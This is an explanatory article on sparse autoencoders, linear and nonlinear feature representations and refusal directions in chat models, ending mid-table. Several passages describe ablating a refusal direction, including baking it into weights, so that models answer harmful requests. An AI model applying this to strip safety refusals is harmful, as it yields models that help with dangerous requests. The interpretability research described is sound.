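# Nonlinear and multidimensional representations of refusal and harm, and what sparse autoencoders make of them

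## The linear assumption, sparse autoencoders and what entanglement means

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a prediction of the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from these numbers. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rebuild each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They hope that each entry will correspond to something a person can name, such as a place, a part of speech or a type of request.

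Safety researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study refusal. Developers train chat models to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, but it is an open question how separate the mechanisms for helping and declining are. Suppose an entry in an autoencoder's dictionary responds both to dangerous requests and to ordinary chemistry. Concluding from this that the model's caution can't be separated from its knowledge of chemistry assumes that the model stores each concept along one straight line, so that one entry can match one concept. If the model represents harm or refusal in some other form, the mixed entry may come from the dictionary rather than the model.

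### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. The vectors then pass through layers that each contain an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The model's activations are the numbers these components produce on a particular text, whereas its weights stay the same across texts.

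The components add to the vector at each position; they do not replace it. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then, leaving out normalisation,

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

This running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it through a linear projection and writes to it by addition. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer writes stays there unless another layer deletes it, so the vector holds many contributions at once. Its individual coordinates have no special status,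 because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions rather than in single coordinates.

### The linear representation hypothesis

In 2013, researchers working with recurrent language models found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as though one direction stood for gender. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), this result helped make the idea of linear representation prominent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the idea the form that most later work uses. In this form, each feature, meaning a property that the model represents, has its own direction, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the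 feature's intensity. A feature can be a very complicated function of the text, because only the last step, from feature to activation vector, has to be linear.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separate two claims inside the hypothesis. One is that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line. The other is that the state of the model is a sparse sum of such representations, with only a few of the many available ones present at a time. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) puts both into a single equation,

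$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where $x$ is the input text, $f(x)$ is the activation, $A$ is a matrix with one column for each feature, and $z(x)$ lists the intensities of the features. The intensities are never negative, and at most $K$ of them differ from zero.

Sparsity allows a model to store more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with the others. A readout along one feature's direction then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call interference in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. When few features are present at once, interference is rare enough for the model to tolerate.

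Either of the two claims can be false while the other is true. Engels and colleagues dispute only the one about lines. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which need two dimensions. They keep the sparse sum but let each term have more than one dimension. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), goes further and argues that the important properties of a linear representation were always that features combine by addition and grow by scaling, not that they are one-dimensional. He expects most interpretability work to adapt with little change if some features turn out to have several dimensions, but he thinks that a failure of addition and scaling would reopen basic questions, such as how to interpret a model's weights.

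Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which all features are linear, from a weak one, on which some are. They regard circles and similar findings as counterexamples to the strong version, and they complain that the weak version is almost impossible to refute. Their list of features that studies have reported as linear includes refusal, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. They also stress that whether a feature looks linear depends heavily on how a researcher defines it. In a model that had learned the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but told the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99 per cent accuracy. For refusal, the equivalent choice is which prompts to count as harmful, and a finding of linearity on one set of prompts may not hold for another.

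Much of the literature nevertheless takes the hypothesis as a working assumption. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. A substantial fraction of the papers they classified cited the hypothesis mainly to justify linear tools such as SAEs.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a list of numbers $a$, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*,

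$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The $W$s are matrices and the $b$s are constant offsets, all learned in training. Each entry of $a$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's decoder direction. This section uses "latent" for the SAE's unit and "feature" for the model's, because whether the two match is in question. An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions; one that Anthropic trained on its Claude model resolved about 13 million. The function $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, or a related function such as JumpReLU, which also zeroes anything below a threshold, or TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest values. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025)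 points out that this design builds in the linear representation hypothesis, through the decoder equation, and superposition, through the surplus of latents over dimensions.

Training minimises a loss with up to three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_s + \lambda_p\,\mathcal{L}_p.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and it rewards latents that together preserve the information in the activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this term, the encoder could produce sparse labels that no longer correspond to the original vector. The second term rewards sparsity. In a common version, it is the sum of the latents' activations, which discourages many small contributions on every token, and $\lambda_s$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active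 latents. TopK designs don't need this penalty because the trainer fixes the number of active latents directly. The third term revives latents that have stopped activating on any input. None of the three terms measures what a latent means, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) observes that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the underlying model's behaviour.

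L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of features for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". An SAE needs four active latents at that token to give each feature its own latent. If its L0 is too low for the data, training pushes it to learn latents that mix features that tend to occur together.

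Since ReLU and TopK leave only positive values standing, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, every reconstruction has the same form:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j\ \text{active}} a_j\,d_j, \qquad a_j > 0,$$

where $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$. The directions are the same for every token of every text. All that varies is which latents are active and how strongly. So a latent can push along its direction but never against it, and a property that runs both ways along one axis takes two latents pointing in opposite directions. A latent cannot swing round as the context changes, either. If the model's own representation of a concept bends or rotates, the SAE can follow it only by handing over from some latents to others.

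### Difference in means, steering and ablation

There is a simpler way to get a direction for a concept, and it needs no dictionary. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations of each set at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracts:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This is the difference-in-means direction. Subtracting the means always gives exactly one vector, whatever the shape of the two clouds of points, so the existence of $r$ is not evidence that harm is one-dimensional. Evidence for that has to come from interventions.

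Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text, $x' = x + \alpha r$. Ablation removes whatever component the activation has along it,

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x,$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ rescaled to length one. The product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ measures how far $x$ extends along the direction, and the subtraction brings that figure to zero while leaving everything perpendicular alone. Steering asks whether the direction is enough to bring a behaviour about. Ablation asks whether the behaviour needs it.

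### The single refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested whether a single direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and selected one. They then tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions not used in the selection. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones. Ablating the direction at every layer and position made the models refuse fewer harmful requests and give unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds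 that yoga can be dangerous.

The ablation's side effects were small, which bears on entanglement. Arditi and colleagues made the ablation permanent through an equivalent change to the weights, then reran standard tests of general knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC), school mathematics (GSM8K) and resistance to common falsehoods (TruthfulQA). For the largest model of each family, the scores changed as follows, in percentage points.

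| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Only the TruthfulQA score fell every time. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies are close to the kinds of questions models refuse.

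This appears to be strong evidence that refusal can be removed without losing capability, since the models lost most of their refusals and kept their mathematical ability. However, the selection procedure discarded any candidate vector whose ablation noticeably changed the model's output on harmless prompts, so the low collateral damage is partly a result of the selection. The claim that such a direction exists still stands, and Arditi and colleagues themselves call the work an "existence proof", but the table describes the cleanest direction they could find rather than refusal as a whole.

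The effect of ablation could also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the altered Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9 per cent without its default system prompt, but to only 22.6 per cent with it. Qwen 7B barely differed between the two conditions. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the prompts did not fully account for the contrast. The ablated direction therefore did not account for everything that kept Llama 2 from complying when its system prompt was present.

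Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a functional label and allow that the direction might instead represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name. The yoga reply's mention of danger is consistent with that doubt. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) revises the single-direction picture and reports several independent refusal directions, as well as cones of them.

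### Two senses of entanglement

Go back to the latent that fires on both chemistry and dangerous requests. It could come about in two quite different ways.

In the first, the model has a single internal quantity, something like "this concerns reactive compounds", and uses it both to answer chemistry questions and to decide whether to refuse. Safety behaviour and capability then depend on the same computation. This is model entanglement, and no improvement in the SAE will make it go away. In the second, the model keeps chemistry and danger apart, and the SAE has merged them into one latent, perhaps because the two often turned up together in the text it was trained on. This is apparent entanglement. (Strictly, the term covers any latent or direction with mixed content, whether or not the model mixes it too.)

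An experimenter cannot distinguish the two cases by ablating the latent's direction. Suppose the model represents chemistry by a direction $c$ and danger by a perpendicular direction $g$, both of length one, and the latent's decoder direction lies halfway between them, at $(c+g)/\sqrt{2}$. A harmless chemistry question produces the activation $c$. Ablating the latent's direction turns it into $\tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2}g$, which halves the chemistry component and introduces a negative danger component. Likewise, a dangerous request with no chemistry in it goes from $g$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}g - \tfrac{1}{2}c$. The experimenter could well see chemistry scores and refusals fall together and report that the model cannot have one without the other, although ablating $g$ alone would have left $c$ unchanged.

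Clean latents can also be misleading, because an SAE might have one latent for chemistry and another for danger while later layers of the model still compute the danger from the chemistry. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from showing that a feature is present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. They warn that the network may not use a feature even if it has a good verbal description. They cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

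The distinction matters in practice. If the entanglement is in the model, a developer who removes dangerous knowledge or strengthens refusal should expect the model to become less useful, and someone who strips out refusal should expect it to become less capable. If the entanglement is only apparent, a better-chosen intervention could change one without affecting the other, and a developer who trusted the mixed latent would have accepted an unnecessary loss of usefulness. The dependence may also go only one way. The results of Arditi and colleagues suggest that a model can keep its knowledge of chemistry after losing refusal, but their experiment doesn't test whether a model that lost its knowledge of chemistry could still recognise dangerous chemistry requests.

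It also takes less evidence to show that refusal can be separated from capability than to show that it can't. One intervention that changes refusal without affecting capability is enough to show that it can. The evidence that it can't is a failed search for such an intervention, which only tells us about the interventions the search covered. A search over single directions, or over latents that have one direction each, covers every possibility only if harm and refusal can each be represented by a single direction. If they can't, the search could miss an intervention that separates refusal from capability.

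## Definitions and tests for multidimensional, curved and nonlinear features

Researchers use "nonlinear" for most of the ways refusal could fail to be a single direction, though these cases have little in common. A model might use one direction for refusing drug questions and another for refusing weapons questions, and linear tools would work well once someone had found both. Or it might store a concept in the length of a vector, which a linear readout can miss altogether.

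### Five alternatives to a single direction

The mildest alternative to a single direction is several independent directions, each with its own intensity that a linear readout can recover. The linear representation hypothesis still holds in this case, and only the assumption that each behaviour has one direction fails. The independent refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues report may be an example.

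A feature can also need several dimensions. The circle of weekdays in GPT-2 lies in a plane, so two linear readouts recover a day's position, but no single readout does. A linear classifier can still pick out any one day, because the days sit at the corners of a heptagon and a line can cut off any corner. It can't separate Monday and Thursday from the rest within the plane, because the days on each side of a line are always consecutive. An accurate linear classifier for one kind of harm therefore doesn't show that harm as a whole is one-dimensional.

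Some concepts seem to lie on curved manifolds, low-dimensional surfaces that bend through a larger space. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents colours on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl. Linear readouts give a point's coordinates in the space containing the bowl, but computing the hue from those coordinates takes a nonlinear step. They acknowledge that the word "manifold" is partly convention and partly hope, because nobody has established that real activations satisfy the mathematical definition.

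A vector's magnitude can also carry information. For example, a vector in one direction could mean "b comes first" at length 1 and "b comes second" at length 0.1, so that the direction identifies the letter and only the length gives its position. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) finds that a direction's meaning can also change with context.

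| Form | Does a linear readout recover it? | Can a sum of a few SAE latents express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent directions | Yes, with one readout per direction | Yes, with one latent per direction, or two if the direction runs both ways |
| Irreducible feature in a flat subspace | Yes, but only with as many readouts as the feature has dimensions | Yes, as a group; no single latent matches the feature |
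| Curved manifold | It recovers the coordinates of the surrounding subspace; the position on the surface usually needs a nonlinear step | Yes, with latents that span the subspace or with many that each cover a small patch (tiling) |
| Magnitude code | No, when several items share the same directions | It can rebuild the vector, but the latents' activations mix the items |
| Context-dependent direction | Only in contexts like the one that supplied the readout | Only if different latents take over in different contexts |

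Several of the "yes" entries have a drawback for anyone who interprets latents one at a time. An SAE can add its latents' directions but not subtract them, so it needs at least three latents to reach every point of a plane, although only two need to be active at once. None of the three has a meaning of its own the way a latent for "Canada" might.

A feature can also be irreducible, curved or both. A circle is both. Points spread through a filled disc would be irreducible without lying on a curve, and a surface built from two independent circles would be curved but reducible.

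### When a feature is irreducible

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a vector $f$ to some of the possible inputs, on which the feature is "active". They then ask whether the vector is really several smaller features side by side. A researcher may rotate and shift it in any way and split the result into two parts:

$$Rf + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}.$$

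The feature is reducible if at least one such split meets either of two conditions. It is separable if the two parts are statistically independent,

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b),$$

and it is a mixture if the points fall into two groups that don't overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p(a,b), \qquad 0<w<1.$$

Here $\delta(b)$ means that $b$ is zero throughout the first group, and $w$ is that group's share of the points. Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of place names as an example of a separable feature, and dog breed as an example of a mixture, with one coordinate per breed and only one active at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can reduce it.

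Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two indices that measure degrees of reducibility. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min\, I(a;b),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other, and the minimum runs over all the ways of splitting $f$. A value of zero means that some split makes the parts independent. The mixture index is

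$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(\,|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]}\,\Big).$$

In two dimensions, this means placing a thin straight band across the cloud of points so that it contains as many of them as possible. The band's half-width is $\epsilon$ times the root-mean-square distance of the points from its centre line, and Engels and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a low mixture index and, despite its name, a high separability index.

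Take points spread evenly round a circle of radius one, with $a=\cos\theta$ and $b=\sin\theta$. Rotating the circle changes nothing, so one orientation stands for all. When $a$ is 1, $b$ must be 0, and when $a$ is 0, $b$ must be 1 or −1. The parts are clearly dependent, and no rotation will help. In fact, $a$ fixes $b$ up to its sign, which makes the mutual information infinite for a perfect circle. (Engels and colleagues estimate it on a grid of 40 by 40 cells, which keeps it finite.)

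A band through the centre of the circle has a half-width of $0.1\times\sqrt{1/2}\approx 0.07$ and holds only 4.5 per cent of the points. A band near the edge holds more, because the circle runs almost parallel to it there. The best position covers values of $a$ from about 0.77 to 1 and holds 22 per cent of the points, so the mixture index is 0.22. Most of the points lie outside the band wherever it is placed, and the circle is irreducible.

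Two independent on/off features, each on half of the time, produce points that fall equally often on the four corners of a square. Knowing $a$ gives no information about $b$, so the separability index is zero and the pair is reducible.

Suppose instead that each feature is on only a tenth of the time, and that the researcher leaves out inputs where both are off. Then $b$ must be on whenever $a$ is off, so the two are no longer independent. The smallest mutual information is about 0.30 bits, so the pair fails the separability condition. However, it meets the mixture condition, because 95 per cent of the remaining points have exactly one feature on and lie on a single diagonal line.

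| Points | Separability index $S$ | Mixture index $M_{0.1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly round a circle | infinite | 0.22 |
| Seven evenly spaced points on a circle | 1.95 bits | 0.29 |
| Two independent features, each on half of the time | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two independent features, each on a tenth of the time, leaving out inputs where both are off | 0.30 bits | 0.95 |

A circular plot is not enough to establish that a feature is irreducible. If a model placed the four seasons evenly around a circle, and each season appeared equally often in its data, the season feature would reduce to two on/off features, because the four points would be the corners of a square.

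The definition depends on how often inputs occur, which matters for refusal because two properties that are independent in ordinary web text, such as mentioning a chemical and intending harm, may be correlated in a collection of harmful prompts. The same pair of directions could then count as reducible on one set of texts and irreducible on the other. Engels and colleagues say their definition is limited because it is purely statistical and involves no interventions.

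They also considered a definition based on what the model does. Under this definition, a subspace represents something if replacing its contents with those from another prompt changes the output to what the other prompt would have given. The representation is multidimensional if the smallest subspace that works has more than one dimension. They did not make this their main definition because it requires a specific set of prompts, which rules out an open-ended search. Someone studying refusal already has a set of prompts and an outcome to measure, so this definition may suit refusal better.

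### The search for circles

In their multidimensional superposition hypothesis, Engels and colleagues write an activation as the sum

$$x(t) = \sum_i V_i\,f_i(t),$$

where $t$ is the input text, each $f_i$ is a low-dimensional irreducible feature that is absent from most inputs, and the matrix $V_i$ places it in its own subspace of the residual stream. As in ordinary superposition, the features outnumber the dimensions and their subspaces are only nearly perpendicular. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of subspaces can still grow exponentially with the size of the residual stream. However, the exponent in their guarantee shrinks with the square of the features' largest dimension. If the guarantee is close to the true limit, a model has a strong incentive to pack each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

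Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find such features. If an SAE had only two latents for a two-dimensional feature, both would have to be active on most inputs where the feature is present, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE is more likely to learn many latents with similar decoder directions in the same plane. They therefore grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. For each group, they reconstructed the activations using only that group's latents and dropped any input on which none of them was active. They then projected the reconstructions onto pairs of principal components, the directions along which the points vary most, and computed the two indices.

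Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. Days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Ranked by the product of $S$ and $1-M$, these clusters came 9th, 28th and 15th. The months fell to 105th under another way of combining the indices, so the ranking narrows the search, but researchers still have to inspect many clusters by eye.

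Inspection of about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters in layer 8 of Mistral 7B revealed circles for days and months. "Winter" tokens lay between December and January, and "weekend" had a separate region between Saturday and Sunday. The inspection revealed no other obviously interesting and clearly irreducible feature in that layer.

It is unclear how much can be concluded from such a short list. In a comment on Mendel's (2024) post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, one of the researchers wrote that interesting geometry "didn't seem ubiquitous", but that the method, the models or the SAEs might have been too limited to reveal it. The search looked at flat, two-dimensional slices, and a feature with four or five dimensions might show no recognizable structure in them.

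Bhalla and colleagues argue that grouping latents by similar decoder directions may not be enough to find a manifold. They look instead for latents that tend to fire together or to exclude one another. Failure to find a multidimensional harm feature by clustering decoder directions would therefore be weak evidence that none exists.

### Whether models compute with the circles

A model can have a circle in its activations and never use it. Engels and colleagues tested this with questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, or what month comes four months after January. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of the 49 day questions and 143 of the 144 month questions, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 evidently had the circles but could not do the arithmetic, answering only 8 and 10 correctly.

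For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues intervened at the token that names the starting day or month. They reduced the activations there to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. They moved the model's point to the position of a different day or month on the circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with the one from a prompt naming that day or month. It usually worked better than transplanting all five principal components.

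The averaging removes any copies of the day that the model stores outside the plane, so the experiment shows that the plane is enough to determine the answer, but not that it is necessary when everything else is intact.

The plane from the SAE clusters worked nearly as well as a circle fitted directly to the activations. Engels and colleagues measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the substituted one, so a negative number means the model switched. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average was −2.58 with the directly fitted circle and −2.01 with a circle fitted in the SAE plane. The SAE plane also transferred better to other layers. In layer 6, the circle fitted directly in layer 8 had almost no effect (0.029), but the SAE plane still produced −2.32. In this case, a group of latents appears to have identified a feature that no single latent expressed, and perhaps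 did so more reliably than a method designed to look for circles.

Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of their models, supports the narrower claim that the circles represent the question and the answer, while the model does the addition with another representation. The paper confirms that the model represents the starting day or month as a point on a circle. To find the month six months after August, the model uses the same neurons as for ordinary addition, which represent numbers with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, rather than simply moving six places around the circle. It then converts the sum back to a position on a circle in late layers. A subspace that controls refusal might likewise represent the input to the decision, or its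 result, and not the computation that connects them.

### The dispute over "linear"

The original title of the paper by Engels and colleagues, "Not all language model features are linear", started an argument. A circle is not a line, but it lies in a plane, and vectors in that plane add to the rest of the activation in the ordinary way. Olah responded in a post for Anthropic by working out what shapes a multidimensional feature can take while meeting his conditions of addition and scaling.

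Scaling is the stricter of the two constraints. It requires every point on the manifold to extend into a ray from the origin. Moving along the ray changes only how strongly the feature is present, so a change of meaning has to be a change of angle. The weekday circles fit this description fairly well. The first principal component of each GPT-2 cluster measured intensity, which showed up as the radius of the circle, and Engels and colleagues suggest that a cone may best describe the whole structure.

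Olah's rays also explain why one-dimensional methods work so often. A researcher who probes or steers for Tuesday is using one ray, along which the feature behaves linearly. The manifold contains infinitely many such rays, and none is special. Olah is less sure what distinguishes a multidimensional feature from a set of one-dimensional features that occur together. He suggests continuity as evidence of a multidimensional feature, for example if midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something similar in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does.

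They now accept the distinction. In the published version, they call their features linear because each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and nonlinear because that subspace has more than one dimension.

Mendel raises a different problem. He reads the superposition hypothesis as saying that what matters is which features are present, and that their directions are arbitrary, apart from some correlations, as long as they are nearly perpendicular. Yet the days of the week lie on their circle in calendar order. Mendel imagines giving someone a complete description of an SAE's latents, including what each one means and which inputs it fires on, and having that person place the directions at random. The resulting activation space would contain the same latents, but it would lose the order of the days and be less useful to the model.

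One commenter replied that the similarities between all pairs of directions are enough to reconstruct their arrangement, except for its overall orientation. If the superposition hypothesis allows a description to include those similarities, it can account for the order of the days. The commenter still agreed with Mendel about the usual, stronger form of the hypothesis, in which it doesn't matter which features overlap with which.

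Olah's and Mendel's views are compatible because they address different questions. Olah asks whether existing methods still apply to a circle, which they mostly do, while Mendel asks whether a list of directions and their labels fully describes the circle, which it doesn't. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) offers a way to state this difference by treating the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. A definition that counts two activation spaces as the same whenever the same latents fire on the same inputs ignores the order of the days of the week.

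Bhalla and colleagues write an activation as a sum of points on manifolds, with only a few manifolds contributing at a time. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that nearby points on a manifold have similar meanings, and that moving the activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" points to the centre of the "Thursday" points changed the model's output probabilities smoothly. They place such structure outside the linear representation hypothesis, although much of it would pass Olah's test. For refusal, asking which of these properties a method relies on is more useful than asking whether refusal is linear.

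### Codes that use magnitude

The clearest known failure of Olah's conditions comes from small recurrent networks. Csordás, Manning and colleagues studied gated recurrent units (GRUs) in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). GRUs read a sequence one token at a time and update a single vector at each step. The researchers trained GRUs of several sizes to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order. After the last symbol, that vector has to contain all the information the network has kept about the sequence.

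The larger networks gave each position in the sequence its own subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. The smallest, with 48 or 64 dimensions, gradually closed the gates that admit new input as they processed the sequence, so each symbol entered the vector at a smaller scale than the one before. To repeat the sequence, such a network outputs the symbol with the largest scale. It then receives this symbol back as input, removes it from the vector and outputs the next largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

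They tested three accounts of the code by trying to change one or more symbols in the stored vector. Two of the accounts assumed a separate subspace, either for each position or for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The third assumed magnitudes. To replace symbol A with symbol B at position $j$, it adds the difference between the two symbols' learned vectors, multiplied by a learned scale for that position:

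$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_B - e_A), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each coordinate has its own scale. The table gives the percentage of attempts after which the network produced the intended sequence.

| Dimensions of the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
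| A subspace for each pair of symbols | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| A scale for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Only the magnitude account works for the smallest networks. Linear classifiers also failed to decode the stored sequence from the 64-dimensional networks, as did a small neural network that output all the positions at once. Only probes that removed the symbols one by one succeeded.

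The reason seems to be limited space. Representing thirty symbols at nine positions would take 270 separate directions in a 64-dimensional vector, whereas an onion representation needs only 30 directions at different scales. In an onion representation, a vector's length encodes position rather than how strongly a feature is present. If the same symbol occurs twice, its two contributions add along the same direction, so an SAE latent for that symbol would record only their sum.

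The right-hand side of the table shows that an intervention can work well even when its assumption about the code is wrong. In the network with 1,024 dimensions, an intervention that assumes the network distinguishes positions by magnitude succeeds 94 per cent of the time, although the network has a separate subspace for every position. The same may be true of Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, since ablating one direction could disrupt a representation that has several dimensions.

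Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and they note that the onion code suits sequences recalled in order, not memory that must be accessed in any order. They still think something similar could arise in large language models, which have to fit many features into a comparatively small residual stream. So far, there is little sign of it. Lee and colleagues' September 2026 survey lists the onion representation only for GRUs. Besides the circles, its counterexamples in language models include a representation in GPT-2 Large that depends on closeness to central points.

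Some direct evidence also suggests that transformers rely on direction more than length. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares equal-sized changes to the angle and length of activations in Pythia, a family of open models. Changing the angle damaged next-word prediction 23 times as much as changing the length in the 410-million-parameter model, and 57 times as much in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The pattern differed in other model families, so the result doesn't rule out magnitude codes elsewhere. It also concerns prediction as a whole, and a rarely used feature could depend on length without affecting the average much.

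## Refusal cones and independent refusal directions

If ablating a direction stops a model from refusing, that direction matters for refusal, but others may matter too. Wollschläger and colleagues studied seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and found that many directions besides the difference-in-means one affect refusal. Some of these directions fill regions of activation space. If refusal occupies such regions, an SAE built from single directions might distort it.

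### Searching for directions by their effects

A difference-in-means direction depends only on where the activations for two sets of prompts lie, and researchers find out afterwards what it does. Wollschläger and colleagues reversed the order. They specified what a refusal direction has to do and then searched for vectors that do it. Their definition requires two properties of a vector $r$:

- *Monotonic scaling*: when a researcher adds $\alpha r$ to the activations, the model becomes more likely to refuse as $\alpha$ grows.
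- *Surgical ablation*: when a researcher ablates $r$, the model answers harmful prompts that it previously refused, and its behaviour on harmless prompts stays the same.

The ablation property therefore requires refusal to be separable from the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

The search starts from a random vector and adjusts it by gradient descent, making many small changes that each lower a loss, while the model's weights stay fixed. The loss is low when adding the vector produces refusals, ablating it produces answers, and ablating it leaves the model's predictions on harmless prompts unchanged. Wollschläger and colleagues generated the target refusals and answers by steering each model with its own difference-in-means direction, so the search favoured vectors whose effects resemble those of that direction.

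The optimised directions suppressed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means directions. In Gemma 2 2B, a judge model's score for harmful compliance was 2.5 per cent without intervention, 78.6 per cent after ablating the difference-in-means direction and 79.9 per cent after ablating the optimised one.

### How much of the cost came from imprecision

The two kinds of ablation differed more in their side effects. TruthfulQA was the only benchmark on which every model listed by Arditi and colleagues got worse after ablation, so it was the best place to look for a real dependence between refusal and something useful. Wollschläger and colleagues compared TruthfulQA scores under both kinds.

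| Model | No ablation | Difference-in-means direction ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
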